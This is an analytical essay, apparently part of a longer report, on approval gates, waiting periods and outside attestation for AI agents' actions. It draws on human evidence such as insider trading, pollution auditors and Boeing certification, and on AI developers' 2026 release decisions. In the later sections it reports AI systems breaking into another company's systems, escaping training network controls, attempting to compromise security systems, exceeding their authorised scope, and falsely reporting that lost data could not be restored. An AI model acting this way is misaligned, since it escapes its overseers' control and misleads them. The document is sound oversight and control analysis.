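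If the requester is stealing, the notice has to go to someone else in the firm. The owner can recognise a payment to the manager's account more easily than the supplier can. As with second approvers, the software should choose the recipients.

Notices can also alert a user whose login has been stolen, a case the firm's figures leave out. The user may be asleep when the thief makes the request, so the wait should last at least until their next working morning. A firm that pays its suppliers once a month does not benefit from payments as fast as crypto transfers.

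### Giving the requester time to reconsider

American gun laws provide evidence on whether a delay changes what people do when no additional person has to approve. Many states have at some time made buyers wait, typically two to seven days, to receive a handgun they have bought. One purpose is to let anger or despair pass.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years, adjusting for factors such as income, poverty, alcohol consumption and age. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides, or roughly 36 fewer a year in a state with an average number of gun deaths.

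A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so Luca and colleagues also studied a federal law, the Brady Act, which imposed a five-day wait from February 1994 to November 1998. It created new waiting periods in 19 states, while the others already had one or could check buyers instantly. The reduction in gun homicides was again 17%. Homicides without guns did not change significantly in either analysis, so people don't seem to have switched to other weapons.

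The result for suicides is weaker. Waiting periods were associated with 7–11% fewer gun suicides over the whole study period, but the finding did not hold up when Luca and colleagues allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some of their estimates also suggest that people partly switched to other methods.

Even the homicide result has limits, because policing, drug use and exposure to lead may have changed differently from state to state, and Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for all such factors. The findings also depend on which states the Brady Act is considered to have affected. An earlier study of the law, by Ludwig and Cook, classified 16 states differently. Luca and colleagues report a statistically significant effect on homicides even for the years that study covered, which they attribute to their more accurate classification.

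The Brady Act's five-day wait also gave the police time to check the buyer's background, so part of the benefit could have come from the police finding a problem rather than from the buyer cooling off. Luca and colleagues separate the two effects statistically, but their estimate for background checks changes with the model they use. They also suggest that a delay might work because a brief opportunity to use the gun passes before the buyer receives it, or because the delay deters people with a short-lived motive from buying one.

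Luca and colleagues' argument rests on research into strong, passing emotions, including a finding that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local football team unexpectedly loses, but approvers at the firm are rarely in a rage. A manager who approves an invoice that the firm should have disputed is more likely to be busy or misinformed, and may be just as busy the next day. The 17% is also a fall in deaths, some of which involved guns that people already owned, so it isn't the share of buyers who changed their minds. Even if 17% of the firm's wrong requests were withdrawn, about nine of the 11 would still go ahead.

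A wait alone gives the requester nothing new to think about, so the firm could combine it with the exercise from Babcock and colleagues' mock lawsuit. The next morning, the gate would show the request again, prompt the requester for the best reason to refuse it, and release the action only if the requester confirms. If the requester doesn't answer, the request would lapse.

This second reading may still catch little, because the requester knows no more than before and will tend to overlook the same things. Suppose the requester misses 40% of the agent's mistakes on each reading, and the misses on the two readings have a correlation of 0.9. The earlier formula for two approvers then gives a joint miss rate of 37.6%, so the number of the agent's mistakes that go ahead falls from 6 a year to 5.6. A requester who has found a new document or spoken to the supplier in the meantime would catch more.

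### Delaying executives' share sales

The strongest test of whether a delay curbs self-interest comes from the stock market. Company executives often know important news before the public does, and American law forbids them to trade on it. Since 2000, Rule 10b5-1 has given them a legal defence if they sell under a plan they set up in good faith before they had such information. Until 2023 the rule set no minimum wait between adopting a plan and selling, so an executive who expected bad news could adopt a plan and sell within days.

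The reform, which took effect in early 2023, requires executives to wait at least 90 days after adopting or changing a plan, and until two business days after the company has published its report for that quarter. By then investors should know most of what the executive knew when setting up the plan. The reform also restricts overlapping plans and plans for a single sale, and requires executives to certify that they have no secret information when they adopt a plan.

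*Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) examines 174,634 share sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Among planned sales whose filings gave the plan's adoption date, the proportion made within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% before the reform to 1.7% after it. Some of that 1.7% came from older plans that the reform did not cover.

Kim and colleagues then looked at how the share price moved after each sale. If a company's shares often fall relative to the market soon after its executives sell, the executives may have known bad news was coming. Before the reform, shares often fell in this way after planned sales, but after the reform prices stayed flat or rose slightly.

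| After the reform, compared with before | Planned sales | Sales outside a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Share return over the next 30 days, relative to the market | 1.9 percentage points higher | 0.8 points higher, on weaker evidence |
| Share return over the next 180 days, relative to the market | 6.3 points higher | No significant change |
| Chance that a sale came before disappointing earnings | 3.4 points lower | No significant change |

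Higher returns here mean that the executives avoided smaller losses by selling. The sales outside plans help rule out other explanations, because a general change in the stock market should have affected both kinds of sale. Share prices fell sharply in 2022, before the reform, and rose strongly after it. When Kim and colleagues left out the 2022 fall, the improvement in returns remained. When they extended the comparison back to 2006, the results were weaker but in the same direction.

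Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates of their plans. Before the reform, executives made unusually good returns on sales soon after adopting a plan and on plans for a single sale. The reform ended these practices, but the executives' abnormal returns did not decline. Divakaruni and colleagues suggest that some executives had restrained themselves before the reform, and that others responded to it by moving their well-timed sales to just within what the rule allows.

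Both papers find that the quick sales stopped, but they disagree on the more important question of whether the executives profited less. One of Kim and colleagues' results fits the more pessimistic view. Executives who had once sold soon after adopting a plan made fewer planned sales after the reform and about as many unplanned ones, which still looked well timed. The 90-day wait stopped these executives from selling soon after adopting a plan, but it didn't change their motives.

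Other safeguards may also have contributed to the improvement. Honigsberg and Jackson (2026), in *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, find Kim and colleagues' evidence persuasive but point out that law firms had been urging companies since 2020 to tighten their own rules on share trading. Many companies have a second approver, since an executive can adopt a plan only after the legal department approves it. The improvement was greatest at companies where quick sales had been common, but these companies had the most room to improve their own checks as well as the most to gain from the 90-day wait. In March 2023, prosecutors also announced the first criminal case over trading under such a plan, and Kim and colleagues accept that fear of prosecution may explain part of the change.

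The delay may have made share prices reflect information less well, since executives' sales can reveal information to the market. Kim and colleagues compared price movements over a few seconds with movements over longer intervals, and found that prices became somewhat less efficient at companies where quick sales had been common. Ye, Zeng and Zhang, in *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compared companies that used the plans with companies that didn't. They found no such decline on five other measures of how well prices reflected information, and noticed that outsiders looked up the affected companies' filings more often after the reform. The two studies used different measures and comparison groups, so it isn't clear which result is right.

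Ye and colleagues also examined companies that stopped using the plans. Their executives' earlier sales had tended to come before a fall in price, which suggests that the companies did not leave only because of the paperwork. The people who avoid a waiting period may be the ones it was meant for, so the firm should check which requests move to another route after it introduces one.

The share-trading evidence also applies to an AI agent that trades, and to other actions whose profit depends on secret news with a known publication date. The waiting period for these actions should last until the news is published, as the American rule requires, because a fixed number of days could end before then. Few of the firm's ordinary requests depend on such news.

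A three-day wait would not stop the engineer from collecting the $2,000 bonus for releasing the online shop by Friday, because the engineer could make the request on Tuesday. The owner would do better to delay the bonus, for example by paying it only if the shop is still working properly a month later. The engineer would then have a reason to find faults before the release.

### When people cancel and try again

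A self-interested requester can benefit from the power to cancel. Even with the 90-day wait, an executive can adopt a plan to sell shares, wait to see how the company is doing, and cancel the plan if good news is on the way.

Kim and colleagues found 311 such cancellations that companies disclosed between June 2023 and June 2025. Share prices tended to rise afterwards, which suggests that some executives cancelled because they expected good news. Nobody has comparable figures from before the reform, so the researchers could not tell whether it changed how common cancellations were. Companies report a cancellation only in their next quarterly or annual report, on average 82 days after it happens.

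Faster disclosure seems to have worked better for another abuse. Executives who donate shares to charity can reduce their taxes more by claiming they made the gift when the price peaked. The reform cut the average reporting delay for these gifts from 55 days to five. The suspicious price pattern then disappeared among gifts worth more than $1 million.

In a sign-off gate, cancelling is usually harmless, and the firm should make it easy. But a requester could stockpile requests. The manager could submit ten payments, let the waiting period run out on all of them, and then release whichever one suits her when the owner is away. To prevent this, the gate should give each request a fixed execution time and start a new wait if anyone changes or postpones it. It should also notify the owner of any cancellation the same day.

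The requester must not be able to shorten the wait or switch it off. Otherwise a manager could change the setting from three days to zero, make the payment and change it back. The gate should apply a longer wait immediately but delay any change that shortens the wait.

### Actions that should not wait

A waiting period can make some problems worse. If a thief has the agent's password, the firm needs to cancel it immediately, because the thief can keep using it during the wait. Fixing a known security flaw can be just as urgent.

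Package tools have the same conflict, since a rule that blocks harmful new versions also blocks repairs. Dependabot lets security updates through without the delay. Hex, a package manager for the programming language Elixir, lifts the wait when the version a project already uses has a known flaw. Cargo, Rust's package manager, is testing a narrower exception, in which the user names the exact version to install early and the software records that choice. *Package managers need to cool down* points out that Cargo's approach leaves no standing exemption to forget about.

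The firm should define its exceptions by type of action and have the software recognise them. Freezing a payment card, withdrawing the agent's access and taking a web page offline all limit harm and can be undone if they turn out to be mistakes, so they can go ahead at once, with a notice to the owner. Unfreezing the card or restoring the agent's access should go through the normal approval process.

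An exception for anything the requester calls urgent would be much too broad. "Pay today or we stop your deliveries" may be a real supplier's last warning, but a fraudster would write the same thing in a forged letter. The payment should stay on hold until the owner, or someone else with no stake in it, has called the supplier on a known number and agreed to release it early.

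## Getting an attestation from outside

Second approvers and waiting periods both rely on someone who can judge a request and has no stake in it. If the firm has no such person, the gate can hold the action until an outsider attests to a specific claim about it.

### What the statement must contain

Suppose the owner wants an outside tester to check the firm's new online shop, because the engineer will earn $2,000 if it goes live by Friday. A letter that reads "We reviewed the shop and found it secure" would be nearly useless at the approval gate. The software could not check which version the tester had seen, and the owner would not know what the tester had skipped. A usable attestation is much narrower, as in this invented example.

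| Part | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | A logged-in customer cannot open another customer's orders |
| System version | Fingerprint of the code and of the settings it ran with |
| Examined | Login, basket and order pages, on a test copy; all 60 planned tests finished |
| Not examined | Phone app (not ready yet); the payment company's systems (no access) |
| Evidence | Results of the 60 tests, which the tester ran and keeps a copy of |
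| Date | 14 September |
| Expiry | 14 October, or any change to the code or settings |

Like an approval, the attestation is void if the fingerprint no longer matches, even if the engineer has changed only one line since the test. The fingerprint has to cover the settings the software actually loaded. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety rules for AI systems that silently left out most of its rules when it ran, so its name and version number were misleading. For an AI agent, the version should include the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions.

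Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the check finished, which set of items it covered, and what the checker left out and why. Their example is a company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and took fingerprints of the pages. It had to exclude 82 addresses where its software might have read only part of the page, usually because it had stopped at a size limit. A genuine fingerprint of half a page is not evidence about the other half. If an attestation doesn't state its scope, the firm should assume it covers only what the attester demonstrably looked at.

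The same company's figures show why the claim must be exact. Of 298 pages that changed between visits, 294 kept the same length. An attester who compared only the lengths of those 294 pages could truthfully sign "The length has not changed", but "The page has not changed" would have been false.

How long an attestation should remain valid depends on what it claims. People can discover new weaknesses in an online shop every week, so a security test goes out of date even if nobody changes the code. "The delivery arrived on 3 September" stays true, but the firm could use it twice to pay the same invoice, so the gate should accept it for only one payment.

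A named person should sign the attestation. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's rules, AI systems may gather evidence for an audit, but only a human with the authority to withhold the audit opinion may issue it.

### Judgements, audits and cryptographic proofs

"Attestation" can mean several things, which support different conclusions. One is a person's judgement, which can settle questions that no fixed rule covers, such as whether the shop is ready for customers. But it can't establish that another competent person would agree, and the experiments with auditors and advisers suggest that it may favour whoever hired the person.

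An organisation's audit can establish that a team followed a stated procedure over a period, usually by checking a sample of records, but it is weak evidence about any single action. If an auditor examined 50 of the firm's 1,000 requests at random, the sample would have about a 35% chance of containing none of the 20 bad ones. Even a perfect audit of past payments can't show that a future payment is correct.

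A cryptographic proof can show that nobody has altered a record. Software takes a fingerprint of each record as the agent acts, combines these into one fingerprint for the whole log, and sends that to an outside witness. If someone later changes or removes a record, the log's fingerprint no longer matches the witness's copy. But the proof can't show that the record was true in the first place. When the agent at SaaStr falsely reported that nobody could restore the lost data, a log protected this way would have preserved the false report.

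In a stronger version, the agent runs inside a protected part of a computer's processor, which signs a report identifying the code that ran. Computer scientists call this "remote attestation", although no person has checked anything. This makes it much harder for the company hosting the agent to invent records before they reach the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that remote attestation proves which code ran but not that the code behaved correctly, and that it fails if an attacker breaks the protected hardware.

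Before the gate allows a single payment or release, a person usually needs to check that particular action. An audit is more useful for deciding whether to trust the agent or the gate in general. Cryptographic proof can support both the check and the audit by protecting the records they rely on.

### Grading an attester's independence

An outside attester can still depend on the firm for money, or on the agent for information. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three questions.

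| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor and the audited system share? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | The same AI model, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting | Anyone, because the evidence is the agent's own account |
| 1 | The same organisation, through a second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the AI provider, but not the agent |
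| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only by inventing records before they enter the log |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component and no route to the data | Only someone who can break the protected hardware |

If a supplier won't disclose which components its system uses, the second grade can't be higher than 1. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weakness. A corrupt auditor will sign a false report, an auditor that runs on the same model tends to overlook the same faults, and altered records can support false claims.

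In one of their examples, which resembles the firm's payments, an agent compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and reports any mismatches. The company's internal audit team has a second agent repeat the comparison, using logs that the AI provider controls.

- The auditors work for the same organisation, so control gets a 1.
- Both agents use the same family of AI models and the same software to reach the data, so shared components get a 0.
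- The operator could rewrite the logs, so the evidence gets a 1.

The audit as a whole therefore gets a 0, the same grade as an agent that reports on itself. An instruction that a supplier hides in a note will probably fool the second agent if it fools the first, and neither agent can tell if an operator rewrites the log.

To improve the audit, the company could hire an outside firm that uses another supplier's model, and use fixed software rules for the comparison. It could also run the agent in protected hardware and give the log's fingerprint to a witness. The grades would then be 2, 3 and 3, and the audit would get a 2 overall. To raise that to a 3, someone other than the company would have to appoint and pay the auditor, which requires no new technology.

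Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate the share of the first agent's missed faults that each audit would find and report. The internal audit finds and reports 5.9% of two types of fault and none of two other types. These figures come from a model whose parameters the researchers stated but did not measure on real audits. The 5.9% is the product of an assumed 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds and a 9.9% chance that the second agent finds the fault. The 9.9% rests on an assumption that 90% of a reviewer's misses have a cause that both agents share. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out whatever the human auditors might notice for themselves.

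A buyer should ask for all three grades, not just the overall grade, which is the lowest of them. In the model, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 finds at least 51.6% of every type of fault, while an outside firm with three 2s finds at least 45.8%, despite its higher overall grade. A 2 for control also isn't necessarily worth as much as a 2 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat their minimum grades for risky systems as placeholders until somebody plants faults in real agents and counts how many the auditors find. They also warn that people who propose such a scheme may have an interest in selling audits.

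The grades can also apply to a human attester. Suppose the firm pays an outside bookkeeper to confirm by hand that each large invoice matches a delivery. The bookkeeper gets a 2 for control. Because a person shares no AI components with the agent, the bookkeeper could also get a 3 for shared components, but only with a separate route to the documents. A bookkeeper who opens whatever the agent has put in a shared folder may see the same forged invoice. If the firm's staff can edit the delivery record, the evidence gets at most a 1, and so does the whole check. Asking the courier for the record would probably help more than hiring a better-known bookkeeper.

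### An experiment with pollution auditors in India

The best evidence on how to hire an outside checker comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke.

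Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly $800 to carry out at a typical textile plant. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

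Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 plants. They chose 233 of these at random for a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
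- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. These colleges never competed for the same audits.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely the readings matched the repeat visits. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

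Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors with independent measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Some of the invented readings were even higher than the true ones, presumably because writing down a safe figure cost less than measuring, even when the plant was very clean.

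Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings as legal 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, where the colleges found 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. So the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the trial. Most of these firms evidently knew how to report accurately and did so when it was in their interest.

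About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

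The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, but many remained above the limit. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

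### Which of the four changes worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of the changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each change separately would have taken many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If auditors were paid from a central fund but plants still chose them, plants could pick lenient ones. If auditors were assigned at random but paid less than the work cost, they would still have a reason to invent readings. If auditors were paid more but there were no repeat visits, they might have kept the extra money instead of spending it on the audits.

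There is some evidence about which individual changes helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus helped, but anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could also explain the jump. The repeat visits may also have helped. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors reported more accurately at those plants if one of their clients had recently been checked.

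A firm that copies only the cheapest of the four changes therefore can't expect the 80% improvement. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

The findings apply best to claims that a second person can check against the facts, such as a pollution reading or "200 boxes arrived on Tuesday". If an attester confirms that the online shop is ready for customers, a later checker may honestly disagree, so paying for agreement could reward attesters for guessing the checker's opinion. It would be better to pay for accuracy only on narrow claims, such as the one about customers' orders.

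### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can sign a certificate but leave much of the checking to the company applying for it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve aircraft designs on its behalf. During the certification of the 737 MAX, the lead administrator of this group was also a Boeing vice-president. Such employees would score 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's first question, even though a government agency issues the final certificate.

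The FAA certified the first 737 MAX model in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. New flight-control software, MCAS, contributed to both crashes.

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an existing aircraft model, and poor communication made the problem worse.

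The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is harsher, blaming faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, but the Inspector General's findings are similar. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that even after the crashes, the Inspector General still found no thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approve designs.

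These findings show that a certificate can be formally correct when the body that issued it has misunderstood the evidence. They don't prove that delegation caused the crashes, because nobody knows what a fully independent certifier would have noticed. The gate should require the claim "Customers cannot see each other's orders", which is stronger than "The tester followed the agreed procedure". Somebody on the firm's side also has to understand what the test covered. An engineer who adds a feature should have to describe the worst it can do, so that the tester doesn't treat it as a small change to an old system.

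### Who selects, pays and rechecks

The software should assign the tester, just as it assigns a second approver. It could pick at random from a list of three that the owner has drawn up. For a payment that benefits the owner, an outsider who would lose money if the payment were wrong, such as a lender or an insurer, should choose the tester.

Gujarat's limit of three years in a row did not prevent false reports, so changing attesters regularly is no substitute for taking the choice of attester away from the requester. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The firm could appoint a tester for two years, as long as the engineer has no say in whether the tester stays.

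The firm should agree on a fee before the work starts and pay the same amount whether the tester signs or refuses. If the engineer's department pays, the tester may hope for more work from the engineer, so the money should come from a budget the owner controls. The tester also shouldn't sell the engineer other services. A price well below the cost of the work is a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat.

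Proper attestations are too expensive for routine requests. At $150 each, covering all 1,000 of the firm's requests would cost $150,000 a year, while the 11 wrong actions that get through self-approval cost $52,800 at $4,800 each. If the firm covered only the 100 most dangerous requests and had one in five rechecked at the same price, it would pay $18,000. Those 100 requests include eight of the wrong actions, and an attester who caught four of them would save $19,200, so the scheme would barely pay for itself. The case for attestation is stronger if a single wrong action could ruin the firm.

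Rechecks should come without warning, from someone who does not compete with the attester or work for them. If the firm rechecks one attestation in five and a recheck always exposes a false statement, an attester who lies once has a 20% chance of being caught. To deter that lie, the loss from being caught must be more than five times the gain from lying. Withholding a $150 fee is not enough if the engineer shares a $2,000 bonus with the tester, but losing several years of work from the firm might be. Someone who lies ten times has an 89% chance of being caught at least once, so rechecks work better against habitual leniency than against a single bribe.

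The attester should send the result directly to the gate, which shows it to the owner and the engineer at the same time. If a refusal goes only to the engineer, the owner may never find out about it.

### Shopping for a lenient attester

A requester who can hide refusals can keep asking until somebody signs. This works even if every attester is honest. Suppose each one has a 20% chance of overlooking a serious fault in the shop. If the engineer may approach up to n attesters and show the owner only a favourable answer, the chance of getting one is:

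1 − 0.8ⁿ

This chance is 20% with one attester, 49% with three and 67% with five. The chances are lower if attesters tend to overlook the same faults, but they still rise with each attempt.

To prevent this, the gate should register each attestation before the work begins and accept signatures only from attesters it assigned. It should treat a registered check that ends without a result as a refusal, because otherwise the engineer could cancel the job as soon as the tester found something. The rule for resubmitting a refused request applies here too, so a corrected version should go back to the same tester, or to a replacement who can see the earlier refusal.

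If the engineer objects that a tester is unreasonable or incompetent, the owner can appoint a second tester, but both opinions should stay attached to the request.

A requester can also seek attestation of an easier claim. If the engineer writes the tester's instructions, they could ask for a check of the login page and leave out the order page, where the fault is. The attestation would be true, and a busy owner might not notice the omission. The firm should set the required claim and minimum tests for each type of action before anyone has a particular release to get approved. If the attestation omits any of these tests, the gate should keep holding the action.

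## When an AI developer approves its own models

An outside bookkeeper can review a payment, but an AI developer usually approves its own requests to release a model or to restart training after something has gone wrong. The largest developers have written procedures for these decisions, and several of their 2026 decisions are public.

### Who decides at each company

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses its *Preparedness Framework* to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to deploy the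 model.

| Who | Part in the decision | Stake in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that build and test the model | Propose the release and supply the evidence | Pay, and often shares, from OpenAI |
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards and whether to deploy | The same, since its members are OpenAI leaders |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendation | Revenue, investment and its own standing |
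| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Oversees the decision and can delay a launch | Less direct, though the foundation owns shares in the company |

Only the board committee can stop a launch that management wants. Peters reported in The Verge in 2024 that it had the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. But the company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests, so its veto depends on what they tell it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to staff use to public release. It says that the advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, but it is unclear who chooses which ones the group sees.

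*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (ailabwatch, 2025) objects that the framework mostly doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. Without such a standard, it's hard to show that an approval broke the rules. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The people who supply the evidence for approvals may also have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this.

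The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final say to the chief executive and an officer in charge of the policy. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust but did not need the consent of either. The trust elects some of the directors, and its members own no shares.

Anthropic's policy also used to contain a pledge to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it. Such a pledge works like a deny rule, because managers commit to it before they know what they would lose by pausing in a particular case. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic rolled it back in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.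 Anthropic argues that a careful developer who pauses alone may leave the field to less careful ones. That may be right, but Anthropic itself now judges whether a rival is too close, and it has the most to lose from pausing when one is.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the plan for handling a dangerous capability goes to internal councils for approval. None of these three procedures requires the consent of anyone outside the developer and its parent organisation.

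### Five decisions to hold back

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a different, still unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic announced several delays.

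| What the developer held back | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Safeguards needed strengthening after the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Stricter safety requirements were not yet in place | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | OpenAI resumed after 11 days |
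| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | Still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic: the first training stage of its next model | Safeguards fell short of what Anthropic wanted for that model | Anthropic plans to start in January |

Reinforcement learning is training in which software rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI announced the first two delays in August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how they ended. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the length of the September halt. Reuters explained why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

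These decisions show that a developer's own approval process can block something the developer wants. They also set the developers back. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its autumn halt put it at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called his company's six-week delay "very substantial". The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative of the five decisions because OpenAI acted on a test result before any release. The other three OpenAI delays followed incidents that would have been hard to ignore.

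The approvals are less reassuring. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release. Part of the evidence was a test with decoy targets, in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Both models ran without the safeguards that protect ordinary users. OpenAI based the test on the Hugging Face incident and also used lessons from it to prepare Astra. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it won't repeat a known failure, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

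One of OpenAI's judgements about its training safeguards also turned out to be wrong. During the August pause, the company strengthened the network controls that keep models in training away from the internet. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. Twenty-three days later, a model in training got past the network restrictions through a flaw in how they handled internet addresses. The model may have been part of a different run, but whoever judged the controls adequate had missed the flaw.

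Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. In November it delayed training anyway. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay, that smaller research runs continued, and that Amodei would extend the delay if progress on security was too slow.

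Refusing can benefit a developer as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, which pushes other companies to copy them. He sees this as a way to raise standards across the industry. A well-publicised delay may therefore also bring some commercial reward. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

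### Why the refusals don't give a miss rate

To know how well a gate works, one needs the share of bad proposals that it stops:

share stopped = bad proposals refused / (bad proposals refused + bad proposals approved)

Suppose all five delays in the table were correct. If the two developers wrongly approved three other proposals in the same period, their gates stopped five of the eight proposals they should have stopped, or 63%. If they wrongly approved 45, the gates stopped 10%. The public would see the same five delays in both cases.

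Outsiders don't have a good count of bad approvals. A released model is public, but its harm may appear months later or never be traced to the approval. Approvals to start a training run or let employees use a model often stay private. Developers also have more reason to announce a refusal than an approval they later regretted. Four of the five refusals came from one company within about two months, so the five aren't independent tests.

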